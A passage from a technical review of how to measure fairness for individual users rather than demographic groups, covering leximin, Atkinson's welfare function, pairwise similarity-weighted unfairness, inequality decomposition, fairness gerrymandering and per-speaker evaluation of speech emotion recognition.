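When two systems have the same minimum score, the lexicographic minimum, or leximin, can break the tie. It compares their second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest, and so on until two scores differ. Systems with scores of (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.8, 0.1) tie on the minimum, but leximin ranks the first higher because its middle user is better off. Diaz ranked the entries to 24 search competitions by leximin and by average score. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones,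 was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. One entry ranked sixth by average and 36th by leximin. These scores are for queries rather than people, but they show that a system's average is a poor guide to its performance on the worst cases.

Leximin gives the worst-off user absolute priority, which can be hard to accept. It would rank a classifier with an accuracy of 0.46 for all ten users above classifier A, even though nine users would each lose 49 percentage points of accuracy and the tenth would gain only one.

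The 10th percentile, the score that a tenth of people fall at or below, is less extreme. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for testing models on data that differ from their training data, uses it to score classifiers that predict star ratings from the text of product reviews. The test set has at least 100,000 reviews, with exactly 75 from each reviewer, so the 10th percentile is computed from the scores of more than 1,300 people. With only ten users, it means little because the result depends heavily on the convention used. One common convention takes the lowest of the ten scores, which is 0.45 for classifier A. Another, the default in some software, interpolates between the lowest and second-lowest scores and gives 0.90.

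Even with many users, the 10th percentile doesn't depend on how low the scores below it are. Suppose a classifier scores 0.20 for nine of its 100 users and 0.95 for the other 91. The 10th percentile is the tenth-lowest score, 0.95, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The mean of the worst tenth includes the nine low scores, which bring it down to (9 × 0.20 + 0.95)/10 = 0.275. Financial analysts use the same calculation, called expected shortfall, to measure the average loss in the worst cases.

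The mean of the worst tenth can still hide differences between the people in that group. Diaz gives an example for a similar measure based on the worst quarter. Among eight users, the two lowest scores are 0.10 and 0.05 under one system and 0.30 and 0.00 under another. The second system does better on the measure, although its worst-served user scores zero. Changes among people above the cutoff don't affect such measures, so an evaluator has to report them alongside the mean.

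### Atkinson's welfare function

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of measures in 1970 that combines the average and the concern for the worst-off in one formula. Economists call it the isoelastic social welfare function:

W_α = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + u_N^(1−α))/N]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≠ 1

W₁ = (u₁ × … × u_N)^(1/N)

The parameter α, which must be 0 or more, sets how much extra weight low scores receive. At α = 0 the formula is the plain average. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, and at α = 2 the harmonic mean. As α grows without limit, W_α approaches the minimum, so one end of the scale corresponds to maximising the total and the other to Rawls's difference principle. For classifier A at α = 2,

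W₂ = 10/(9/0.95 + 1/0.45) = 0.855

The value is the score that, if everyone had it, would be as good by this standard as the actual distribution of scores. An evaluator who chooses α = 2 would accept a classifier with an accuracy of 0.855 for everyone in place of classifier A, giving up 4.5 points of average accuracy for equality. For classifier B, the evaluator would give up less than one point. Classifier A's value falls to 0.73 with α = 5 and to 0.461, just above the minimum, with α = 100.

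Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller introduced the function to emotion recognition, but they print the factor 1/N outside the outer power instead of inside. In that form, ten users who all had an accuracy of 0.90 would receive a value of 0.009 at α = 2, instead of the correct 0.90. They also report that the value drops for every model as α increases. Mathematically, this happens for any unequal list of scores, so the informative comparison is between models at the same α.

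It is easier to choose α by looking at how it weights small improvements. A small gain for a person with score u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. For classifier A, a one-point gain for the tenth user counts as much as a gain of (0.95/0.45)^α points for one of the others, which is 2.1 points at α = 1, 4.5 at α = 2 and 42 at α = 5. A value of α that economists consider strongly egalitarian can be mild for accuracy, because accuracies often span a narrower range than incomes. If scores on a two-class task lie between chance level, 0.50, and 1, one score is at most twice another, so at α = 2 the lower scorer gets at most four times the weight. Incomes can differ by a factor of a hundred, which at α = 2 gives the poorer person 10,000 times the weight.

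A moderate α doesn't guarantee protection for the worst-off. Diaz compares a system that gives three users scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 with one that gives each of them 0.25. The geometric mean, W₁, is 0.45 for the first system, so it ranks higher even though one user scores only 0.1. The order narrowly reverses at α = 2, where W₂ is 0.248 for the first system and 0.25 for the second.

Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller think that the people affected by an application should choose the measure. They suggest a large α for digital health, where a guaranteed minimum for each speaker may matter most, and a Gini of 0 where an application demands equal outcomes. In their view, the welfare function has an advantage over the Gini because it doesn't assume that equality is the fairest result. For any finite α, provided that all scores are above zero, W_α always rises when one person's score rises and the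 others stay the same, and it never rises when everyone's score falls.

If α is 1 or more, a single score of zero makes W_α zero, however well the system works for everybody else. In the podcast data, every model that Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller tested had at least one speaker with a UAR of 0, so W_α could not separate the models when α was 1 or more. Search researchers avoid this problem by replacing zeros with a small number such as 0.00001, but the result then depends heavily on that number. For nine users at 0.95 and one at zero, the geometric mean is 0.30 with a replacement value of 0.00001 and 0.48 with 0.001.

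Economists often express the same information as an index of inequality, the Atkinson index:

A_α = 1 − W_α/μ

This is the share of the average that one could give up for equality without loss. At α = 2 it is 0.05 for classifier A, which matches the Gini by coincidence, and 0.01 for classifier B, so it distinguishes the two classifiers where the Gini does not. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), which applies the index to experiments on website users, lists other useful properties. The index doesn't change if the number of users grows and the distribution stays the same, or if every score is multiplied by the same constant. Because of the second property, the index, like the Gini, measures only inequality, while W_α also reflects the level of performance.

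The Atkinson index also needs care when applied to errors. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) proposes it for model losses as well as incomes, and notes that a larger parameter makes it more sensitive to the lower end of the distribution. That end holds the poor when the index measures incomes, but the people the system serves best when it measures errors. Gowaikar and colleagues report an index of 0.96 for the joke ratings at an infinite parameter, where the formula becomes 1 minus the smallest error divided by the average error. The smallest error was therefore 4% of the average, but the index contains almost no information about the worst-served person. Computing it on accuracy, or on any score where higher is better, puts the worst-served people at the lower end.

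### Weighting gaps by similarity

None of these measures takes account of how alike two people are, as Pairwise User unFairness (PUF) from Rampisela and colleagues does. In the notation used here, its formula is

PUF = [2/(N(N − 1))] × (sum over all pairs i < j of sim(i, j) × |uᵢ − uⱼ|)

There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so PUF is the average gap after weighting. Both the similarity sim(i, j) and the scores must lie between 0 and 1. (The printed formula counts each pair in both orders, which doubles the result. With two identical users at 1 and 0 it would give 2, outside the stated range of 0 to 1.)

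Classifier A's ten users form 45 pairs, nine of which include the tenth user. If all ten users are identical, PUF is 9 × 0.50/45 = 0.10. PUF falls to 0.02 if the tenth user's similarity to each of the others is 0.2, and to 0 if that similarity is 0. The similarity among the nine well-served users does not affect PUF, because there are no performance gaps between them.

Rampisela and colleagues tested PUF with seven recommenders on four datasets of music, video and film choices. When they made the recommendations irrelevant for a growing share of users, PUF and the standard deviation peaked at a share of one half, but the Gini kept rising. If a share f of users score 0 and the rest score 1, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), which is highest at one half, while the Gini is f, or undefined once every user scores 0. The researchers consider the Gini's behaviour undesirable because it rises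 as recommendation quality falls. An economist could reply that inequality really is greater when one person in ten has everything than when half do.

Another test used the same similarities and gaps throughout but changed which gap was assigned to which pair. When the most similar pairs had the smallest gaps, PUF was close to 0, as intended. When the most similar pairs had the largest gaps, PUF rose but stayed below 0.2, because most of the simulated users had little in common. A PUF of 0.1 can therefore be near the worst possible value for one population but unremarkable for another.

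The results for real recommenders show that PUF, like the standard deviation, can rate a recommender as fair even when it performs poorly for most users. On the video data, the worst of the seven recommenders placed a relevant item in the top ten for only 4% of users, compared with 13% for the most effective. The worst recommender also had the lowest PUF and the lowest standard deviation, so both measures rank it as the fairest. The Gini instead ranks it as the least fair and the most effective recommender as the fairest. PUF was also 0.0003 or less for all seven recommenders on these data, which makes differences between them hard to interpret.

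Every PUF score depends on how the evaluator measures similarity between users. Rampisela and colleagues compared users' past choices in two ways. Jaccard similarity divides the number of items two users share by the number that either has chosen. Cosine similarity divides the number of shared items by the square root of the product of the two users' totals. If one person has watched ten films and another has watched the same ten plus 30 more, their Jaccard similarity is 10/40 = 0.25 and their cosine similarity is 10/√(10 × 40) = 0.5, so the same performance gap between them counts twice as much under cosine similarity. On one of the film datasets, switching from cosine to Jaccard lowered every recommender's PUF by about 40%. The researchers also rescaled the similarities within each dataset so that the least similar pair scored 0 and the most similar pair scored 1, which means PUF scores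 from different datasets can't be compared directly.

In a further experiment for her thesis, Rampisela compared users partly by the genres they watched and partly by the individual films. Giving the films more weight made every recommender appear fairer, because people who like the same genres often haven't seen the same films. The recommenders' fairness ranking stayed the same, as it did when she switched between cosine and Jaccard similarity, but in these tests the choice of similarity measure largely determined how unfair each one appeared.

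## Would comparing demographic groups find the badly served users?

Comparing demographic groups finds badly served users when a system's failures are concentrated in a group the evaluator checked. It misses badly served people whose group does well on average. Disaggregated evaluation, which reports a metric separately for each part of the population, often covers only groups because comparing them takes just a few demographic labels, whereas measuring performance per person requires many examples from each person.

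### What group comparisons find

The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin type. IBM's program was right for 87.9% of the faces, but its error rate varied enormously:

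| Group | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% |

The error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, so a comparison by gender or skin type alone would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women. The other two programs also did worst on this group, with error rates of 34.5% for Face++ and 20.8% for Microsoft.

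These figures describe software from 2017, but they show the main strength of a group comparison, which is that one photograph of each person is enough when errors are counted over hundreds of people. One photograph of each person can't show whether IBM's program would misclassify the same third of darker-skinned women every time, or whether each woman had a one-in-three chance of being misclassified in any new picture.

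More recently, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. They dispute the common assumption that larger and newer models are steadily closing the performance gaps between accents.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that language models responding directly to speech give to speakers with six accents. For LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for a Southern British accent than for an Eastern European one. For Qwen3-Omni, which had the highest scores overall, the largest gap between accents was 0.14 points. Replies to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of head-to-head comparisons and lost to replies for every other accent. The models were about equally polite to everyone, and 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness ended in a tie. The evidence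 for a gap in helpfulness is mixed, though, because when a language model judge picked the best and worst from sets of replies, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that nine audio models were relatively robust to the speaker's accent and gender when answering multiple-choice questions. The difference in tasks may explain why this result is more reassuring, since a model can choose the right option even if it mishears a few words, while advice can become slightly less useful in many ways.

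All these results are averages for an accent or a gender, so even when the gap between groups is small, a few speakers of each accent may get useless replies.

### How much inequality lies within groups

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) uses a family of inequality indices from economics to measure how much a group comparison leaves out.

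They first translate each outcome into a number, the person's benefit. The benefit function depends on the kind of fairness at issue. For equal accuracy, a correct label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For demographic parity, everyone the classifier accepts gets 1 and everyone it refuses gets 0. For individual fairness they propose

b = ŷ − y + 1

where y is the label a person deserves, ŷ is the label the classifier assigns, and 1 is the desirable label. A loan applicant who would repay but is refused has a benefit of 0. Anyone who gets the correct decision has 1, and a future defaulter who gets a loan has 2. This version asks that people who deserve the same outcome receive the same outcome, so it avoids the distance measure that Dwork and colleagues need. Where a system makes many decisions about each person, per-person performance can serve as the benefit.

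The next step is to measure how unequal the benefits are. For N people with an average benefit of μ, the generalized entropy index is

E_α = [1/(Nα(α − 1))] × Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1], for α other than 0 and 1

Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments, which makes the index equal to σ²/(2μ²), where σ is the standard deviation.

The reason for choosing this index is that, unlike the Gini coefficient, it splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. With α = 2, for groups g of size n_g and average benefit μ_g,

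between = ½ × Σ_g (n_g/N) × [(μ_g/μ)² − 1]

within = Σ_g (n_g/N) × (μ_g/μ)² × E₂(g)

The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if every person had their group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

Suppose four people have accuracies of 1.0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7. The mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.045, so the index is 0.045/(2 × 0.49) = 0.046. How much of this a group comparison detects depends entirely on who is grouped with whom:

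| Grouping | Group averages | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.7) | 0.70, 0.70 | 0 | 0.046 |
| (1.0, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.4) | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Each person alone | 1.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.046 | 0 |

With the first grouping, the groups have the same average accuracy, even though one person has an accuracy of 0.4. With the second, differences between the group averages account for half of the inequality.

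A group comparison can even favour the worse classifier. Speicher and colleagues give an example with ten people in three groups, five of whom deserve the desirable label. One classifier wrongly refuses two of the deserving people and wrongly accepts two of the others. A second makes three mistakes of each kind. The index over all ten people is 0.2 for the first classifier and 0.3 for the second. But the average benefits of the three groups are 1.00, 1.25 and 0.75 under the first classifier and 1.00 each under the second. The second classifier's wrongful refusals and acceptances cancel out within every group, so the between-group part of its index is 0, compared with 0.025 for the first. Comparing the groups' accuracy would have revealed a problem, since the second classifier is wrong about everybody in one group.

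Speicher and colleagues found the same imbalance in real data. They used records of 5,786 criminal defendants assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and trained their own classifiers to predict who would commit a crime within two years. When they varied the share of defendants labelled high-risk, the overall index for one classifier, a logistic regression, reached almost 0.6, while the part between groups defined by gender and race never exceeded about 0.01.

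Much of that contrast arises because each defendant receives only one prediction. Every mistake then creates inequality between people, even if the classifier is equally reliable for all of them. Suppose everyone has a 70% chance of a correct label, with a correct label counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The index will be about 0.21/(2 × 0.49) = 0.21, and if the groups are large, almost all of that inequality will be within them. The COMPAS result therefore doesn't show that the classifier was less reliable for some defendants than for others of the same race and gender.

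### A recommender that looks fair to groups

Recommenders offer a somewhat better test because each user gets a whole list of suggestions. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) computed the same inequality measures for groups and for individual users, which earlier research had not done. They used four small language models from 2024 as recommenders (GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each prompt listed up to ten of a user's past choices, plus up to ten later ones as examples of good recommendations. They ran every model with and without the user's demographic details in the prompt, and including them generally made little difference.

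They scored the top ten suggestions with NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for correct suggestions near the top of the list. A user's score is 0 if none of the ten matches anything the user went on to choose. To form groups, the researchers combined three characteristics in each dataset: gender, age and occupation for films; gender, age and continent for music; and degree, field of study and years of experience for jobs. GLM-4-9B produced these results without demographic details in the prompt:

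| Data | Users | Groups | Users with at least one hit | Gini across groups | Gini across users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 620 | 12 | 37.7% | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Music artists | 16,611 | 29 | 65.8% | 0.162 | 0.462 |
| Job titles | 523 | 36 | 5.4% | 0.828 | 0.956 |

On the film data, the service looked fairly equal across the 12 groups, but the scores of individual users were extremely unequal. The difference was even larger on the Atkinson index, which was 0.015 between groups and 0.636 across users. On every dataset, all three measures that the researchers applied to both groups and individuals showed more inequality between individuals. Two conventional recommenders gave similar results.

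The individual Gini of 0.705 needs a caution, however. About 62% of the film users had no hit at all, and that alone forces the coefficient to be high. If a share z of users score 0, then

G = z + (1 − z) × G₊

where G₊ is the Gini among the users who scored above 0. Even if the model had served all the other users equally well, the Gini would have been 0.62. Solving for G₊ gives about 0.22 for films and 0.18 for music. Most of the measured inequality is thus between users with at least one hit and users with none, and a single list of ten suggestions is thin evidence for deciding that the model fails a particular user.

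Averaging within groups also smooths scores, whatever the groups are. The standard deviation across individual film users was 0.330. If users had been put at random into groups of 31, the median size of the actual groups, the group averages would have had a standard deviation of about 0.330/√31 = 0.06. For the actual demographic groups it was 0.055, so gender, age and occupation separated well-served users from badly served ones no better than random grouping would have. In this case the group comparison correctly showed little demographic bias, but it was no help in finding the users who got nothing from the recommender.

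Group comparisons may still help in choosing between systems. On each of the three datasets, the model that was fairest to groups was also fairest to individuals by both the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index. That may be because both measures divide by the mean, and the fairest model had the highest or joint-highest average score each time. On the film data, however, the standard deviation was lowest across groups for GLM-4-9B but lowest across users for Llama-3.1-8B, the least effective of the four models. When Rampisela and colleagues ranked all eight combinations of model and prompt, no individual measure consistently produced the same order as any group measure.

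### Smaller and smaller groups

One response is to divide people more finely. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, explain why this can be necessary. They imagine a population that is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. A classifier accepts only Black men and white women:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
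| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The acceptance rate is 50% for each race and for each gender, so an audit that checks the two characteristics separately finds nothing wrong. Yet the classifier refuses every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result. It can happen without bad intentions, because equalising rates by race and by gender during training doesn't prevent it. The same thing can happen with accuracy.

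Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing groups further never reduces the between-group part of their index. In the example above, that part is 0 when an evaluator compares races alone or genders alone, and 0.5, the whole index, when the evaluator compares all four combinations of race and gender. On the COMPAS data, the between-group share generally grew as they moved from two groups defined by gender to 18 defined by gender, race and age, but it stayed small. If an evaluator keeps dividing until each person is a separate group, the between-group part equals the whole index.

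In practice, the groups become too small to compare long before that. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, more than the number of film users in *Stairway to Fairness*. The paper's job data had 523 users in 36 groups, with a median group size of seven and a minimum of one. Only about 28 users had a hit, so at least eight groups must have scored 0. These zeros help explain why the Gini across groups was as high as 0.828, but they are weak evidence of which groups the model serves badly. When 95% of users score 0, seven people drawn at random will all score 0 about two times in three.

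Kearns and colleagues weight each disparity by the group's share of the population, so a large gap in a tiny group counts for little. This protects the audit against flukes, but it would also make the audit overlook a single person for whom the system never works. Searching a large collection of possible subgroups is also computationally hard.

Recruiting more people doesn't remove the difficulty. Even with 16,611 users, the music data contained a demographic group with only one user. Individual comparisons need more examples from each person, and finer demographic labels can't substitute for them. Many causes of failure don't correspond to any demographic label. In the call-centre example, the classifier failed Ben because his volume was unrelated to his mood. He could have the same age and accent as another man whose calls the classifier always labels correctly.

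### Enforcing group fairness can make individuals worse off

Developers also use group comparisons as training targets. Speicher and colleagues show that this can increase inequality between individuals. Suppose classifier A has the lowest overall inequality index of all the available classifiers, and classifier B has the lowest between-group part. If B's between-group part is lower than A's, its within-group part must be higher than A's by more than that difference, because B's overall index is higher.

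They tested this on the COMPAS data with an existing method that equalises how often a classifier wrongly labels white and non-white defendants high-risk. As they tightened the constraint, the between-group part fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. The overall index also rose over part of the range, though it stayed between roughly 0.16 and 0.175 throughout. The between-group part started at only about 0.004, so removing it completely could have reduced overall inequality only slightly.

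*An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness* (Chien and Lee, 2024) found a conflict between group fairness and similar-treatment fairness in emotion recognition. The groups were the men and women who labelled the recordings, not the speakers. Raters often disagree about what they hear. In IEMOCAP, a collection of acted English conversations, the final label matched the men's consensus for 81% of clips and the women's for only 60%, although four of the six raters were women. In BIIC-Podcast, a much larger collection of Taiwanese Mandarin speech with 89 raters, the figures were 64% for men and 70% for women. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to label emotion the way one group does.

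To counter this, Chien and Lee trained emotion detectors with two extra objectives. One discouraged the detector from encoding information about the raters' gender. The other brought the detector's internal representations of clips associated with male and female raters closer together. Chien and Lee measured group fairness on clips where men and women had disagreed, using a parity score that is ideally 0. For similar-treatment fairness, they used a consistency score, which is higher when the detector treats a clip and its 20 nearest neighbours alike.

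In their first experiment, Chien and Lee varied the share of disputed clips from which the detector learned to ignore gender. As the share grew, parity tended to improve and consistency tended to worsen, with a marked drop once the share passed 70%. Consistency generally fell by less than 4% on IEMOCAP but by up to around 20% on the podcasts. Chien and Lee attribute the difference to the greater variety among the 89 podcast raters.

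For the second experiment they sorted the disputed clips into four equal parts according to how far apart the male and female representations were. They then trained detectors to close the distance in one part at a time. These are the results for the podcasts:

| Emotion | Parity score, closest quarter | Parity score, farthest quarter | Consistency, closest quarter | Consistency, farthest quarter |
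|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.426 | 0.402 | 0.675 | 0.508 |
| Happiness | 0.382 | 0.354 | 0.682 | 0.632 |
| Anger | 0.354 | 0.282 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| Sadness | 0.274 | 0.252 | 0.668 | 0.634 |

Closing the larger distances improved parity and reduced consistency for all four emotions. The trade-off looks poor for neutral speech, where parity improved by 0.024 while consistency fell by 0.167. On IEMOCAP, parity also improved and consistency also fell for every emotion, although some differences were tiny, such as a fall in consistency from 0.577 to 0.569 for happiness. This fits Dwork and colleagues' result that treating similar people similarly guarantees parity only between groups that are close together.

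Chien and Lee compared different sets of training clips, so the table isolates the effect of enforcing group fairness less cleanly than a comparison with an unconstrained detector would. A consistency score also doesn't measure whether the detector is right about a speaker, so finding the badly served speakers still requires scoring each speaker's clips separately.

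## What did per-speaker evaluation find in emotion recognition?

When researchers scored emotion classifiers separately for each speaker, they found wide gaps between speakers, and the classifiers often did worse on most speakers than the pooled score suggests. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller also tested whether giving the classifier a few sample clips from each new speaker would help. When the clips covered every emotion, the mean score over speakers rose on all three of their tasks. There is weaker evidence that the clips help the speakers with the lowest scores.

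### The two speech collections

Per-speaker scores predict how well a system will work for new users only if the test speakers are absent from the training data. Many published results don't meet this condition. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an audit of 21 model-dataset pairs. The auditors trained each model once with clips split at random, so the same people could appear in both training and testing, and once with the test speakers held out. The random split roughly reproduced the published scores, but holding the speakers out lowered them by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The auditors attribute the drop to models memorising speakers.

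Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller used two collections that keep training and test speakers apart. In FAU-AIBO, 51 German children give commands to Aibo, a robot dog made by Sony. The children thought the dog was obeying them, but a human operator was making it perform a fixed sequence of actions, some of them disobedient, to provoke emotional reactions. The test set contains 8,257 clips from 25 children. In the two-class task, the classifier separates negative speech from everything else. The five-class task has these test clips:

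| Class | Test clips | Average per child |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5,377 | 215 |
| Emphatic | 1,508 | 60 |
| Angry, irritated or reprimanding | 611 | 24 |
| Other | 546 | 22 |
| Joyful, or affectionate as if to a baby | 215 | 9 |

These counts come from *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009), which introduced the field's first open competition. Entrants received the test clips in random order, without any information about who was speaking, so they had no direct way to compute a score for each child or adapt their systems to individual children.

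The second collection, MSP-Podcast, contains English speech from published podcasts. Software selects clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds that seem likely to express a target emotion, and at least five people then label each one (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025, *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*). Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller used the clips labelled angry, happy, neutral or sad, 44,586 for training and 20,845 for testing. Unlike the children in FAU-AIBO, who all did the same activity, podcast speakers talk about different subjects, and some may never sound angry or sad.

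### How enrolment works

Enrolment means collecting a few samples from a new user before the system starts work. In an earlier version, *Exploring speaker enrolment for few-shot personalisation* (2022), the samples could contain any emotion, which the researchers tried to remove so that only the speaker's general vocal characteristics remained. Other researchers used a neutral sample to show how a person normally sounds. The 2024 method keeps the emotion and uses one sample of each emotion class, so the classifier has an example of how the speaker sounds when angry, for example.

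For each speaker, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller set aside the first clip of every emotion. The system then classifies a new clip in six steps:

1. An encoder converts the new clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents how it sounds. The encoder is a version of wav2vec 2.0, a large speech network, that had already been trained to rate emotion on continuous scales.
2. The same encoder converts each enrolment clip into an embedding.
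3. The system measures how similar the new clip is to each enrolment clip by taking the dot product of their embeddings. It divides the result by the square root of the embedding's length, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range.
4. A softmax function turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. The system averages the enrolment embeddings using these weights and adds the result to the new clip's embedding.
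6. A small neural network assigns an emotion label based on the sum.

Writing e for the new clip's embedding, e₁, …, e_K for the enrolment embeddings and d for their length, steps 3 to 5 are

wₖ = exp(e · eₖ/√d) / [exp(e · e₁/√d) + … + exp(e · e_K/√d)]

output = e + w₁e₁ + … + w_K e_K

Suppose the scaled similarities to a speaker's angry, happy, neutral and sad samples are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The weights are then about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so the angry sample has the most influence on the result. This procedure is called attention. The full version runs several of these comparisons in parallel.

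The researchers trained all the parts together on speakers from the training set. A new speaker requires only the samples, not retraining. The emotion labels determine which samples go in, but they don't appear in the formula, so the network has to recognise from the sound which sample is angry.

Somebody still has to provide correctly labelled samples. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller warn that the method may fail if a user supplies wrong ones, by accident or on purpose. It may also be hard to get a natural sample of anger from someone who has just installed an app.

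### What enrolment changed

They compared a baseline without enrolment with three versions that used neutral samples only, emotional samples only, or both. These are the most informative results:

| Task and version | Pooled UAR | Mean over speakers | Gini | Worst speaker | Best speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 2 classes: baseline | 0.677 | 0.699 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Children, 2 classes: all samples | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.073 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
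| Children, 5 classes: baseline | 0.443 | 0.406 | 0.160 | 0.053 | 0.806 |
| Children, 5 classes: neutral sample | 0.424 | 0.399 | 0.118 | 0.214 | 0.614 |
| Children, 5 classes: all samples | 0.452 | 0.428 | 0.106 | 0.189 | 0.576 |
| Podcasts, 4 classes: baseline | 0.567 | 0.438 | 0.242 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Podcasts, 4 classes: all samples | 0.563 | 0.479 | 0.201 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The podcast results best illustrate why per-speaker evaluation matters. Pooled UAR hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at that number would see no reason to collect samples. But the mean over speakers rose by 0.041 and the Gini coefficient fell by 17%. About half of that fall came from a 9% drop in the average gap between two speakers, from 0.212 to 0.193. The rest came from the higher mean, because the Gini coefficient divides by the mean.

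On the five-class child task, using a single neutral sample lowered both averages but raised the worst score from 0.053, far below the chance level of 0.20, to 0.214. The best score fell from 0.806 to 0.614. Whether this version is better than the baseline depends on whether the worst-served child or the total number of correct labels matters more. Using all the samples avoided most of this conflict, since it gave the highest pooled UAR and a worst score of 0.189. Its best score was even lower, at 0.576, so the gap between children narrowed partly because the best score fell.

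The evidence for these differences is uneven. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller give confidence intervals only for pooled UAR. On the two-class task, the interval is 0.666 to 0.689 for the baseline and 0.707 to 0.729 for full enrolment, so the improvement is clear. On the other two tasks the intervals overlap. The per-speaker means, Gini coefficients, and lowest and highest scores have no intervals, although the lowest and highest scores are the least reliable numbers in the table. Podcast speakers' scores range from 0 to 1 under every version, which suggests some speakers have very few clips. The worst speaker may also be a different person in each version, and the paper doesn't report how many speakers did worse with enrolment than without it.

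The paper also doesn't explain how it scores speakers who never express one of the emotions. Some common software gives a recall of 0 to any emotion that the classifier predicts but the speaker never expresses. Suppose a speaker has 20 neutral clips and 10 happy ones, and the classifier's only mistake is to label one neutral clip "sad". The speaker's UAR is 0.975 when averaged over the two emotions that occur, but 0.65 if the software adds a recall of 0 for sadness. Such a rule could explain part of the difference between the podcast baseline's pooled UAR and its mean over speakers.

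Using silence where a speaker had no clip of an emotion could also exaggerate the benefit of enrolment. A silent sample reveals that the speaker never expresses that emotion in these recordings, so the network could score higher by not predicting it, without getting any better at interpreting the speaker's voice. In real use, a person who gave no angry sample might still get angry later. Replacing some of the available samples with silence during testing would show how much this clue affects the results.

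### Few speakers reach the pooled score

An independent analysis by researchers at Apple found a similar difference between pooled and per-speaker scores. Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, trained four models to recognise six emotions in the same podcast collection. One model used traditional measurements of pitch and frequency, and the others used features from the pre-trained speech networks HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper. The researchers then counted how many speakers had a UAR above two thresholds:

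| Features | Pooled UAR | Speakers above 0.50 | Speakers above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.58 | 21.1% | 2.3% |
| HuBERT | 0.67 | 34.4% | 3.1% |
| WavLM | 0.69 | 40.6% | 3.1% |
| Whisper | 0.68 | 39.1% | 4.7% |

WavLM's pooled UAR was 0.69, but about 60% of speakers scored 0.50 or less. (The paper's conclusion gives about 60% as the share above 0.50, which doesn't match its results.) Choosing a model by pooled UAR would favour WavLM, but Whisper had more speakers above 0.75 (4.7% versus 3.1%). That comparison is fragile because the difference may be only two people. The test set has 244 speakers, but the percentages fit a count of 128, which would make them six people and four.

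Mitra and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to uncertain labels and partly to the large share of neutral speech in the training data. For most sad clips, Whisper's top prediction was "neutral" and its second was "sad". Counting a clip as correct when either of the top two predictions matches the label raises the share of speakers above 0.75 from 4.7% to 22.7%. Some of that increase would occur with any model, because two predictions out of six are more likely to include the right answer than one.

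They also checked whether low scores reflect an unusual mix of emotions. Among 51 speakers from an earlier version of the test set, they found no strong relationship between a speaker's mix of emotions and UAR. This somewhat eases the concern about the scoring problem described above, but 51 speakers is a small sample, and the scoring rule they used may differ from Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller's.

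### Do better models treat speakers more equally?

In their 2025 replication study, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested whether gaps between speakers shrink whenever overall performance improves, which would let developers concentrate on pooled UAR. They used 43 audio models, from small networks using hand-designed acoustic features to recent transformers. They trained each model on the same three tasks and computed the Gini coefficient of its per-speaker scores. They excluded models whose UAR was within 0.01 of chance. Judging by the published scores, this left 31 to 33 models per task.

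| Task | Average Gini | Correlation of Gini with pooled UAR | With year of publication | With number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 2 classes | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Children, 5 classes | 0.139 | −0.015 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Podcasts, 4 classes | 0.329 | −0.344 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

These are rank correlations, and a negative one means that models with more of the quantity in question tended to be more equal.

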